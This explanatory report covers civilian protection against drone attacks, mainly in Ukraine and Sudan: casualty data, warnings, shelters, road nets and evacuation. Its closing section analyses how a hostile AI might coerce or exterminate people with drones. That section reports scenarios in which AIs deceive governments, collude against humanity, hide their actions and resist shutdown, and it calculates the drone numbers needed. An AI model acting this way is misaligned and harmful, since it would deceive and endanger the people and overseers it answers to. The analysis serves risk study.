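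## How civilians are protected when drones are not shot down

Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, lies across the Dnipro River from Russian forces, who occupied the city until November 2022. Small drones cross the river within minutes, so the kinds of radars, gun crews and interceptors that reduce the number of drones reaching Kyiv have almost no time to work. Kherson's residents depend mostly on passive defense.

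### Kherson

*They are hunting us* (2025) reports that, from July 2024, Russian drone operators systematically attacked people in the city as they walked, cycled, waited for buses or sat in their yards. The UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed 91 people for the paper and matched 124 videos to specific places. The footage showed that the operators could see their targets were civilians. The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity and were meant mainly to spread terror. It could not check Russian claims of similar Ukrainian attacks across the river because Russia did not cooperate.

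The paper covered Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 km of river. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 people killed and 1,405 injured by drones there between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. By October, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) had found attacks along more than 300 km, across three regions. Local authorities reported over 200 dead and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. The Commission now also concluded that Russia was using the drones to drive people out, which is the crime against humanity of forcible transfer.

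The attacks also cut people off from help. The head of one ambulance service in the Kherson region told the Commission of Inquiry that drones had hit most of its vehicles, and had hit one of them again 12 days after it returned to service. An injured man walked for about two hours to a place where an ambulance could collect him. Most shops, pharmacies, clinics and transport services in the affected places closed. According to *Deadly drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), aid workers and officials could not safely pass through some villages, and older and disabled people suffered most because they tend to stay behind.

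Almost 80% of Kherson's prewar population of about 283,000 has left, a regional official said in ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026). The head of the city administration said in November that about 65,000 people remained, according to ForUA's *У Херсоні залишаються близько 65 тисяч людей* (2026).

Local officials also told ABC News that Russian attacks of all kinds were killing or injuring around 20 people a day in the city. At that rate, 7,300 people would be killed or injured in a year, or one in nine of those who remain. Across the whole region, 1,502 people have been killed and 9,625 injured since February 2022, an average of fewer than seven a day, so the officials were probably describing an unusually bad period.

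### Casualties by weapon

UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine attributed 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries to short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. The mission verifies each casualty individually. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports that these drones killed 111 people and injured 710 in July 2026, the most in any month of the war. Both figures are more than a quarter of the totals for the war's first 38 months.

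The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026) gives the latest full breakdown. The last row of the table is the totals minus the other three rows.

| Weapon, October 2026 | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
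| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |
| Total | 372 | 1,981 | 100% |

The table's first row combines missiles with drones, so it can't show how many people long-range drones hurt. The table also doesn't show how many casualties better shelter would have prevented. In the table, 22% of glide bomb casualties died, compared with 15% of small-drone casualties. This difference matters for shelters because a basement that stops grenade fragments may collapse under a bomb.

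From January to October 2026 the mission verified 2,957 deaths and 17,218 injuries, 63% more casualties than in the same months of 2025. Casualties rose even though Ukraine stopped between 82% and 91.5% of long-range drones in most months that year.

Casualties in the Kherson region fell in October to six killed and 105 injured. The monitoring mission thinks this was partly because of a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson city. During the ceasefire, the mission found no casualties in the region from attacks, though mines still killed or injured people.

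### Sudan

Both sides in Sudan's civil war have used drones, and most civilians have had no air defenses or public warning system. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, besieged the city of El Fasher for about 18 months until they captured it in October 2025. Residents dug trenches and bunkers under and beside their homes. On 19 September a drone hit a mosque there during dawn prayers and killed more than 70 people. In December, strikes on a kindergarten and a hospital in Kalogi, a town in South Kordofan, killed 114 people, 63 of them children, according to the World Health Organization.

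The Kalogi strikes killed more people in a day than short-range drones killed in all of Ukraine in July 2026. The weapons differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about Ukraine's defenses, but it shows how much the death toll depends on whether people are gathered in one place without warning. A hole in the ground can protect a family from fragments at night, but not when they are at a mosque, a clinic or a food distribution.

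### Warnings

How much a warning protects people depends on what they can do before the drone arrives. In Ukraine, the military tracks incoming drones with radar and microphones, and the authorities sound sirens and send phone alerts. If a drone is first detected at the border, a town 100 km inside has 33 minutes if the drone flies at 180 km/h, or 12 minutes at 500 km/h. At those speeds, a city 30 km from the border has ten minutes or less than four.

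People usually get no warning of small drones. The regional official told ABC News that Kherson's residents get no alert before one crosses the river. They listen for the buzzing instead. One aid worker heard a drone behind her, ran, and reached a basement in time.

Warning is the cheapest protection per person. Ukraine's acoustic network costs less than €2 per person for a population of 30 million, and the warnings go to phones people already have.

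There is good evidence that responding to alerts saves lives. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2023), Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak used location data from millions of phones to show that people moved when an alert sounded, but less and less as the months went by. The researchers estimated that if people had kept responding as they had at the start, 8 to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided.

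People understandably stop responding to alerts. In March 2026 the Kyiv region reported damage on eight days. If it had at least one alert every day, which is a reasonable assumption, about three-quarters of those days passed without damage anywhere in a region where millions of people live, and nearly every alert was a false alarm for any one household.

Alerting by district instead of by region in Ukraine more than halves the time people spend under alert for each drone, and avoids alerting districts the drone never enters. An average region is about 155 km across, which a Shahed takes some 50 minutes to cross. The country's 136 districts average about 67 km across, which takes 22 minutes. Israel has gone much further, with roughly 1,700 alert areas averaging 13 km² each. Areas this small work best for unguided rockets, because a drone can turn and the authorities have to warn everyone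 it might still reach.

### Public shelters

Finland has the most complete shelter program of any country its size. Anyone who puts up a residential building of 1,200 m² or more has to include a shelter and pay for it. In 2023 the Interior Ministry counted about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million people, or 86% of the population. The standard is 0.75 m² of floor per person. In peacetime the shelters serve as storage rooms, parking garages, sports halls and swimming pools, and the owners must be able to clear them within 72 hours.

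Assuming reinforced space costs $3,000 per m² to build, a place in such a shelter would cost about $2,250, or perhaps $2,500 with toilets, ventilation and entrances. Shelter is cheaper where buildings already have basements or the city has a subway, as Kyiv does. Kherson has also put concrete shelters on the streets of its most dangerous district for people caught outside.

Finland's shelters have not yet been tested in war, so the evidence comes from elsewhere, and much of it concerns failures. In June 2023, three people died outside a Kyiv clinic because they could not get into its locked shelter. On 2 November 2026, several bombs hit a school and its underground shelter in Komyshuvakha, in southeastern Ukraine, where people had gathered to receive aid. *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026) reports that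 Ukrainian authorities later put the death toll at 72, with four people missing. The shelter would have protected them all from a small drone, but it also put them in one place when a much heavier weapon struck.

Shelters fail more often because people cannot reach them in time than because bombs destroy them. Suppose people need three minutes to wake up, dress and leave, and then walk at 80 m a minute. A drone crossing a 40 km radar horizon at 180 km/h gives them thirteen minutes, enough to reach a shelter 800 m away. At 500 km/h they have about five minutes and can walk only 160 m. By the same formula as for radar sites, a city of 100 km² needs at least 60 shelters in the first case and 1,500 in the second. Jet-powered drones thus create much the same problem for shelters as they do for interceptors. The city needs the same number of shelter places but has to divide them among 25 times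 as many sites. Finland's 72-hour allowance for getting shelters ready suits a country that expects to see a war coming, but once the war starts the shelters have to stay clear.

### Reinforced rooms at home

Israel deals with short warnings by putting shelters inside homes. Since the early 1990s, after Iraq fired missiles at its cities, it has required new homes to include a reinforced concrete room with a steel door and a steel window cover. The room can also be used as a bedroom or study. A family can reach it in seconds, which matters in towns near Gaza, where people have had as little as 15 seconds to take cover from rockets.

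The price is higher because each room serves only one household. If adding a room to an existing home costs $40,000, also an assumed figure, an average household of 3.2 people needs $12,500 per person, five times the cost of a place in a communal shelter. Building the room as part of a new home is cheaper. The bigger drawback is that a rule for new buildings takes decades to cover everyone. Israeli builders estimated in 2025 that 56% of homes still had no such room. People without one tend to live in older and cheaper housing.

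Reinforced rooms protect well against blast and fragments, but the standard for them doesn't cover a direct hit by a large missile. In June 2025, an Iranian ballistic missile struck an apartment building in Petah Tikva and killed people inside their reinforced rooms. A Shahed's warhead is about a tenth the size of a large ballistic missile's, so the rooms should protect people better in an attack by drones alone than that case suggests.

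### Nets over roads

Near the front, Ukraine hangs netting on poles above and beside roads, so that a small drone snags or explodes before it reaches a vehicle. A serviceman interviewed for 24 Канал's *Военный рассказал, какой должна быть защита от дронов на прифронтовых территориях* (2026) says the nets have saved people from several kinds of drone and must be built before a road comes within drone range. Ukraine had covered more than 2,200 km of frontline roads by mid-November, according to UNN's *На прифронтовых дорогах Украины обустроили более 2200 км антидроновой защиты* (2026). Ukrinform's *На Херсонщині антидроновими сітками закрили близько 270 кілометрів доріг* (2026) reports that nets covered about 270 km of road in the Kherson region by September.

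At an assumed $20,000 per kilometer, the Kherson nets cost $5.4 million, or about $83 for each person left in the city. That cost is low enough to explain why Ukraine made road protection a national priority through 2028 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*). But the wide use of nets is weak evidence of how many lives they save. Nobody has published a comparison of casualties on netted and open roads, and one would be hard to interpret because crews net the most dangerous roads first.

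Nets do not stop artillery or glide bombs, and they need constant repair because weather and fire damage them. Their cost rises with the length of road covered. The 2,200 km already covered is little more than 1% of Ukraine's public roads. That is reasonable against drones that threaten only a strip along the front, but nets would be a poor way to protect people from drones that could take off anywhere.

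### Changed routines

People in Kherson stay indoors as much as they can. When they do go out, they choose cloudy days or walk under trees. Human Rights Watch describes residents who scan each street for a hiding place while watching the ground for mines that drones have dropped. One woman told the Commission of Inquiry that she could no longer hang laundry outside, because it would show that someone lived there.

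These measures cost the government nothing, but they are expensive for the people who take them. Someone who earns $500 a month and misses one working day in five loses $1,200 a year, which is half the assumed price of a shelter place that would last for decades.

It is also the least reliable protection. By mid-2025, residents were reporting drones at night and in bad weather, and more strikes farther from the river. Drone operators attacked homes as well as streets. Some trips also can't be postponed. Strikes in Kherson this summer hit a mechanic cycling to work and a garbage truck, among other targets, according to RFE/RL's *Ukrainians In Kherson 'Hunted' Daily By Russian Drones*.

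### Evacuation

Leaving is the only measure on this list that removes the danger completely, at least for people with somewhere safe to go. On 27 August the governor of the Kherson region urged the city's residents to leave before winter because power, water, gas and heating might fail for long periods, according to LB.ua's *Розбита ТЕЦ і дронове сафарі. Як Херсон готується до тяжкої зими* (2026). Drones were only part of the reason. A place can become unlivable because repair crews can't work there, even if no remaining resident is hit.

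Housing evacuees is a recurring cost. At an assumed $200 a month per person, one year of housing costs $2,400, about as much as a place in a communal shelter. Housing Kherson's 220,000 departed residents would cost more than $500 million a year, though many of them pay for their own housing.

Many of those who remain refuse to leave because they fear having nowhere to live, according to PBS News' *A brief ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine opens a perilous escape window* (2026). The journey can also be dangerous. The last inhabitants have left some villages near Kherson, but other people have returned to the city after evacuating, according to 24 Канал's *З деяких сіл виїхали останні мешканці* (2026).

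Evacuating most of a city also prevents a smaller share of casualties from drones than from random shelling. If shells fell at random, removing four-fifths of the people would prevent about four-fifths of the casualties. But a drone operator with a camera searches for people, and can usually find someone among 65,000. The number of casualties then depends more on the number of drones than on how many people remain, and each person who stays runs a higher risk. Kherson's recent toll of 20 casualties a day, about three times the region's average since 2022, is consistent with this, though an increase in attacks could also explain it.

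Evacuation also requires a safer place within reach. Western Ukraine has served as one, with no reported strikes in June. In a months-long campaign against the whole population, there might be no such place.

### Paying per person instead of per square kilometer

The cost of interceptors and radars grows with the area they cover, so they are very expensive per person in the countryside, while the cost of shelters grows with the number of people. The next table compares the two costs over 20 years, using the price of CBO's small-drone package at its closest and widest spacing and the assumed shelter prices of $2,500 and $12,500.

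| Place | People per sq mi | Package, 25 sq mi | Package, 557 sq mi | Communal shelter | Room at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 10,000 | $2,100 | $95 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| Suburb | 2,000 | $10,600 | $470 | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| Countryside | 20 | $1,056,000 | $47,400 | $2,500 | $12,500 |

In a city, widely spaced active defenses cost far less per person than shelters, and densely spaced ones cost slightly less. In the countryside, communal shelters and shelter rooms at home are both cheaper than either layout. Widely spaced defenses become cheaper per person than communal shelters above about 380 people per square mile, and cheaper than shelter rooms at home above about 76.

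Protecting the fifth of Americans who live outside urban areas would cost about $170 billion with communal shelters or $840 billion with shelter rooms at home. Protecting the same people with the widely spaced packages would cost nearly $3 trillion over 20 years. Most shelters would last more than 20 years, while the packages would need new equipment every four or five years.

However, the cheaper shelter estimate is too optimistic for the countryside, because a communal shelter needs a few dozen people within a short walk and farms don't have that many. Finland requires shelters only in large buildings, so Helsinki has more shelter places than residents, while people in detached houses often have none. Shelters can protect places that interceptors can't, but so far even the best program has mostly covered places where interceptors would also be cheap. Protecting scattered homes would require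 either something closer to the Israeli approach, at Israeli prices, or simple dugouts like those in El Fasher.

An interceptor that stops a drone protects homes and power stations as well as the people in them, whereas a shelter protects only the people who are inside it during the attack.

### Hours, not months

A shelter space of 0.75 m² per person is enough to sit in. People can stay there for a night, perhaps for a few days, but they have to come out to work, buy food, see a doctor and look after relatives. Russia's shift toward daytime attacks in late 2026 made protection harder, because a reinforced bedroom doesn't protect people who are away from home. *Three days of daylight drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia attacked Kyiv by day for three days running at the start of December, in strikes that UN monitors called among the most intense since 2022. Over about the same days,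 Russian attacks on Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia killed at least 33 people, five of them in a strike on a Kyiv shopping center, and injured 217, according to LB.ua's *ООН* (2026).

Moving some activities underground can protect the people doing them. Kharkiv holds school classes in subway stations and in schools built below ground, so children can learn while sheltered. Operating rooms can also move underground, but farming, deliveries and power line repairs can't, and everyone else depends on that work to survive a long war.

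The benefit of passive defense can be estimated by multiplying the share of people warned in time, the share of those who take shelter, and the share of harm that the shelters prevent. If these are 90%, 50% and 80%, casualties fall by 36%. In November, when 1,137 drones got past Ukraine's defenses, that would have had the same effect as stopping another 409 of them, or raising the interception rate from 82% to 89%. If repeated alarms wear people down until only a fifth of those warned take shelter, casualties fall by 14%, which is equivalent to stopping about 164 drones.

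## What a hostile AI would gain by attacking undefended people

Governments usually attack civilians to win something from another government, and they can stop when they get it or give up on it. Some researchers who study catastrophic risks worry about a different attacker, an artificial intelligence (AI) that turns against people in general. No AI has done this, so the evidence consists of arguments and scenarios, though some of their assumptions can be checked against the record of drones in real wars.

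In this section, "hostile" describes only the AI's behavior. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe would not require an AI that is conscious or wants to hurt anybody. It could come from a system with the wrong goals, from people misusing AI, or from companies and countries racing to deploy it. They think the severity would depend partly on what the AI could reach, how well safeguards held, and whether the survivors could recover.

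### Drones in the written scenarios

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released a fictional video called *Slaughterbots*, in which tiny autonomous drones hunt down individual people. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, from about 2018, starts from a deliberately simple model with 10 billion people, no defenses, and at most one death per drone. At $30 each, then the price of a cheap camera drone, the drones would cost $300 billion, not counting delivery.

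Turchin guesses that a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for such a weapon, so each drone would have to cost less than $10, and perhaps less than $1. The drones would also need a range of more than 1,000 km, and defenses would have to lag behind them. Armies would have to build swarms as strategic weapons against civilians, and more advanced AI would have to arrive late enough to leave years for building the fleets. Turchin concludes that drones alone could cause human extinction but probably won't, and puts the chance at about 1%. He sees a larger danger that drones would help cause a collapse during a world war.

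In late 2026, those conditions mostly look further from being met. Drones that can cross a country are not nearly that cheap, since even a Russian decoy costs at least $2,000. Ukraine stops most long-range drones, although defenses lag badly against small ones near the front. AI has not been slow to advance, either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in September that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities."

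Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, then at a Cambridge University center for the study of existential risk, considered a lower threshold: whether swarms of autonomous weapons could kill a million people across several regions of the world. They thought this unlikely in the near term, partly because nobody made enough drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Russia launched more than that in one week of May 2026, so this part of the argument no longer holds. They also argued that states already had more destructive weapons, which is still true.

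An AI might not need superhuman intelligence to be a serious enemy. If one system could do whatever a skilled person can do at a computer, the hardware used to train it might run hundreds of millions of copies. Those copies could earn money, recruit human helpers, break into other systems and run factories that make ordinary weapons. This argument assumes that the copies would cooperate against people, and that people would not shut them down before they had secured a base.

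Keeping itself running after a victory would be a harder problem for the AI. It needs electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which now depend on human workers. If it killed those workers before it had robots that could keep the economy going and build more robots, it would soon stop running. Unless it could hide a project of that size, governments would have a chance to attack before the project was finished.

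*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, avoids this problem by having people build the robots willingly. American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own government that the other side is arming. By the end of 2028 the new factories are producing a million robots a month. The two AIs then agree to replace themselves with a single successor, which waits until people trust it. In mid-2030 it kills most of humanity with biological weapons and uses drones only afterwards, to kill the few survivors.

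In May 2025, RAND, an American research organization, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change. Michael Vermeer, its first author, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to kill them all by any conceivable means. He reports that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The study did not examine drones as a weapon in their own right, and they appear only as a way of spreading disease, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

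This literature contains few concrete calculations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) attributes this to people who worry about a sudden loss of control concentrating more on preventing such an AI or making its goals safe than on working out what it would do. The paper's own example goes from a superintelligent AI to biological weapons and drones, then directly to extinction.

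How much a hostile AI would gain by attacking undefended people depends on whether it is trying to force people to obey, end organized resistance, or kill everyone.

### Forcing people to obey

An AI that wanted obedience would have to show that it could strike somewhere and that refusing its demands would bring more strikes. This would not require killing many people. The demands might be modest, such as leaving certain data centers running.

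Defenders would then face something close to the every-site standard, because any hit helps the attacker make its point. If an AI sent ten drones a day for 30 days, defenders would need about a 99.8% chance of stopping each drone to have even odds of a month without a hit. In its best month of 2026, Ukraine stopped 91.5% of attacking drones.

An attacker needs fewer drones for each successful strike on an undefended place. At Ukraine's November interception rate, it has to launch between five and six drones on average to get one through, and at the May rate about twelve. Where there is no defense, one is usually enough. Protecting 99 towns out of 100 would not increase the number of drones needed for the first successful strike if the attacker knew which town was unprotected and didn't care which one it hit.

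However, a drone attack that gets through does not necessarily make people obey. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, the Existential Risk Observatory points to the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The raid killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Netherlands' population of nine million, and the country then surrendered. But Ukraine kept fighting in the first ten months of 2026, when the UN verified 2,957 civilian deaths there, also about 0.01% of the population.

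The comparison suggests that the number of deaths explains little by itself. In 1940 the German army was already winning on the ground and could occupy the country, whereas Russia could not occupy Ukraine. An AI with drones but no ground force would be more like Russia. It could hurt people anywhere, but it would need robots or human allies to make them do anything more complicated than stay away.

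A threat would also reveal the AI's existence, and its equipment might be easy to find. An AI running in a few large data centers would have to defend its own sites, including power supplies and chip factories, and governments could choose which to attack. Threats against undefended towns would be most useful to an AI that had already spread to places governments couldn't find or didn't dare to strike.

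### Ending organized resistance

An AI that wanted to stop people from fighting back would have to disable governments, armed forces, communications, electricity and weapons factories. These targets are far fewer than towns, and militaries already put them on their defended asset lists. Attacking undefended people would therefore do little to achieve this aim directly. It might still help by drawing defenses away, as the German raids of 1942 did when Britain moved guns to its historic towns.

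Ukraine's record suggests that this would take a great deal of force. The country has lost most of its generating capacity to occupation and years of air attacks, but the state still functions. Governments can move commanders, repair power lines and spread production among small workshops. The AI might also need the systems it was damaging. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the ability to carry on without human support, extinction as a goal, control of the necessary physical systems, and the ability to win people's help while hiding its actions.

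In *AI 2027*, the AI avoids a battle. It advises officials, runs much of the economy and helps design the weapons on both sides, so by the time it attacks, nobody is left to organize a defense. Drones matter little in this part of the scenario, which depends mainly on governments handing over control. Interceptors beside a town would not affect that.

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to the RAND study is that it tested whether an AI could cause extinction rather than whether it could gain control. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in a territory. Once they have broken its ability to resist, they can do what they like with the people for as long as they stay in charge. An AI that gained control could likewise take years or centuries to cause extinction. This is a fair criticism of any argument that treats the difficulty of killing everyone as proof of safety. But it doesn't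 show that an AI could gain control, and the RAND team had deliberately limited its study to extinction.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that many local authorities should control physical security, including defense against drones, and that they should not all depend on the same AI. An attacker would then have to defeat each of them separately. Buterin adds that the AI must be unable to hack all the defenses at once, and that people must still want to defend themselves.

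This partly conflicts with the case for shared protection. If every town relies on the same nationwide warning network, one successful cyberattack could leave them all without warning. Local sensors that keep working when the network fails would reduce that danger, though they would cost more and give less warning.

### Killing everyone

An AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to reach about 8.3 billion people, most of whom live outside any defended place. A simple formula gives the number of drones this would take:

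Drones needed = people ÷ (people killed per arriving drone × share of drones arriving).

Nobody publishes the average number of people killed by each arriving drone, meaning one that gets past the defenses whether or not it hits anything, but casualty records give rough upper limits. Long-range missiles and drones together killed 177 civilians in Ukraine in October 2026. If about 1,000 drones got through that month, a number between the August and November figures, each killed fewer than 0.2 people on average, even if drones caused all the deaths. In the United Arab Emirates, Iranian attacks of all kinds had killed ten civilians by 8 April, while roughly 140 drones had probably landed, which gives at most about 0.07 deaths per drone.

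In November, 18% of Russia's long-range drones got past defenses. The table compares that with a world without defenses and includes Turchin's assumption of one death per drone.

Current production is harder to establish. Russia launched an average of about 5,900 long-range drones a month in the months with published figures, a rate of about 70,000 a year. For small drones, the best single figure is President Zelensky's statement in October 2024 that Ukraine could make four million drones of all kinds a year. The last column assumes an automated industry that makes 12 million drones in its first year and doubles its output every year after that. The first-year figure is the rate at which the factories in *AI 2027* make robots.

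| Deaths per arriving drone | Share arriving | Drones needed | Years at 70,000 a year | Years at 4 million a year | Years with output doubling annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.3 billion | 119,000 | 2,100 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 42 billion | 593,000 | 10,400 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 231 billion | 3.3 million | 58,000 | 15 |
| 0.07 | 18% | 659 billion | 9.4 million | 165,000 | 16 |

At anything like present production, drones alone could not kill everyone. If four million drones a year each killed one person, the world's population would still grow, because births exceed deaths by about 70 million a year. This estimate also overstates what the attacker could do, since most of those drones can fly only a few kilometers, and someone or something would have to carry them close to their targets.

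Halving the deaths per drone doubles the number of drones needed. So does halving the share that arrives, which would happen if the interception rate rose from 82% to 91%. The death rates are the weakest part of the estimate. They may be too low, because Russia and Iran aimed many of their drones at power stations, refineries and ports. Single strikes have also killed far more people, as at the mosque in El Fasher. But the calculation attributes every missile death to drones, which pushes the rates up, and survivors would become harder to find as they scattered and hid. Even at an average of ten deaths per arriving drone, fifty times the higher wartime figure, the attack would take 830 million drones in a world without defenses, or more than 200 years of production at four million a year.

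The last column is much less sensitive to these assumptions. The bottom row requires 80 times as many drones as the top one, but with annual doubling, building them takes only six years longer. If an AI controlled an industry that could keep doubling for a decade or more, defenses would delay an attack by only years. The disagreement is then about whether the industry could find enough materials and energy, and whether people would allow it to grow, given that factories on that scale would be hard to hide.

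The calculation also helps explain why drones play such a small part in *AI 2027*. The attack comes about 18 months after production reaches a million robots a month. With annual doubling, the factories would have made about 24 million machines in that time, or one for every 350 people. *AI 2027* projects somewhat faster growth, but there would still be far fewer machines than people. A force of that size could threaten a small number of survivors but not kill billions of people one at a time.

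Meeting the lower bar that Maas and colleagues set, a million deaths, would take five million drones at 0.2 deaths per arriving drone if there were no defenses, or about 28 million at Ukraine's November interception rate. Five million is little more than one year of the output Zelensky described. Most of those drones could not reach civilians far from the front, and armies want them for other purposes, but a shortage of drones is no longer a good reason to rule out such an attack.

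#### Defended places and scattered people

Suppose the world defended 80% of its people well enough to stop 90% of drones, and left the rest undefended. If each drone that got through killed 0.2 people on average, an attacker would need 8.3 billion drones to kill the 1.7 billion undefended people and 332 billion to kill the 6.6 billion defended people. The defenses would multiply the number of drones needed to kill everyone by about eight, but the undefended fifth of humanity would account for only 2.4% of that number, so an attacker would probably start with them.

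Turchin makes a similar calculation for a much smaller group, the people in bunkers, warships and defended military sites. The calculation allows hundreds of drones per death, which adds only about a billion drones to the total because the group is so small. Very strong protection for a few million people therefore hardly slows an attack on everyone else.

People outside the defended sites would still have the advantage of being hard to find. Dispersal hurts the defenders when they must protect every site, but it helps them when the attacker must kill everyone, because the attacker then has to succeed everywhere. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

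Suppose there were 10,000 isolated communities and the AI had a 99.9% chance of destroying each one. About ten would survive on average, and the chance that none did would be about one in 22,000. If the AI could attack the remaining communities again with the same chance of success, the expected number of survivors would fall to 0.01. Scattered people would be safe only if the attacker ran out of drones, broke down, or lost the ability to search. Whether an AI could maintain itself without human workers therefore matters a great deal if it wants to leave no survivors.

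### How an AI would differ from a human attacker

Human attackers usually care about legitimacy and symbols, but writers on AI risk often assume that an AI would not. Choussat (2026) points out that most countries have no motive to build drones that kill indiscriminately, because telling targets apart is useful on a battlefield, though states might be tempted to use such drones as a deterrent or supply them to terrorist proxies. An army also needs soldiers, allies and trading partners who will put up with what it does.

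An attacker's attachment to symbolic targets sometimes helps the defenders, as when Russia keeps sending drones at well-defended Kyiv. An AI that valued every death equally would switch to undefended places as soon as that saved it drones. Its gains would then exactly equal the defenders' losses, which is the hardest case for defenders in the game theory because no heavily guarded target would keep drawing its drones.

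This difference is inferred rather than observed, and there are two reasons to doubt it. Some human attackers already show very little restraint, as the UN investigation in Kherson and the strikes in Sudan show. An AI might also care a lot about its reputation for as long as it needed people. In *AI 2027*, the AI spends years earning trust and kills nobody openly until it no longer depends on human help. An AI that began by bombing villages would lose that help immediately. Indifference to legitimacy is therefore most plausible late in a takeover, when the AI has less need to apply pressure by attacking soft targets.

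A second claimed difference is that an AI would know more about where the gaps in defenses are, because it could read satellite images, intercepted messages and stolen plans faster than any human staff. Human attackers, including Ukraine and Russia, already study the defenses they face, but the claim that an AI would do this much better is a prediction.

Knowing which towns are undefended helps an attacker more when more of the country is defended. It adds little when only a tenth of towns have any defenses, as in the earlier example of hidden batteries. If four-fifths of towns have a perfect defense, a random strike succeeds 20% of the time, and knowing every gap raises that to 100%. Most people today live outside any air defense, so a map of the gaps would be of little use to an AI, but keeping the gaps secret would become more important as coverage improved.

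The most important difference would probably be coordination across countries. Much of the protection described so far relies on some places being safe. Israel and Kuwait had help from other countries, and Ukrainians from the front could move west. If attacks came everywhere at once, no country could spare its defenses for another and evacuees would have nowhere to go. A human government can already attack many countries within a region, as Iran did when it attacked six Gulf states within weeks in 2026, but no attacker has done this worldwide.

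A hostile AI could attack whole populations only if it controlled drones in many countries, either by building them or by taking them over. Taking them over has practical limits because people steer most small drones, some of them through a cable that no outsider can hack from a distance. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a study by a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to examine the barriers that will slow the American military's adoption of AI. It suggests that AI could prove harder to adopt in physical systems than in office work such as intelligence analysis. If armed forces are slow to give AI control of their drones, a hostile AI will also have fewer drones to seize. Cheaper and better autonomous guidance would weaken this protection over time.

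Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found present AI systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, though there have been recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Those cases are evidence that an AI can do things nobody asked for, but they don't show how one would fight a war.

### Easier means than drones

An AI capable of building and directing billions of drones could probably do harm in other ways with less effort. In September 2026, Axios listed the routes to harm that worry experts, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the concentration of power, but not drones. Turchin expects other weapons could outperform drones, and Maas and colleagues see a much higher potential for global catastrophe where military AI is combined with nuclear weapons.

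If that is right, covering every village with interceptors would do little to protect people from a hostile AI. The AI could switch to another method of attack, as with airport metal detectors. In *AI 2027*, drones hunt survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines, whom air defenses around towns would not protect either.

But the other methods also have limits. The RAND team thought that a nuclear war would leave survivors, and that isolated communities would be the main obstacle to extinction by disease. An AI would then need a way to reach those communities, and drones are an obvious candidate. Buterin also doubts that a biological attack would work as well as it does in the scenario, because a world with technology that advanced would also have better air filters, sensors and medicines. An AI that already held a powerful position would have much to lose from an attack that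 partly failed, so defenses that could not save everyone might still deter it.

That argument assumes that people would have capable AIs on their side. Buterin calls for AIs that run locally and are loyal to their users. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo answers that in the scenario's worse ending people never work out how to make AIs loyal. The Chinese and American AIs have reasons to oppose each other, but they make a deal at humanity's expense. A local defense run by an AI that had joined such a deal would not deter an attack, so towns would need some equipment that people could operate without the AI.
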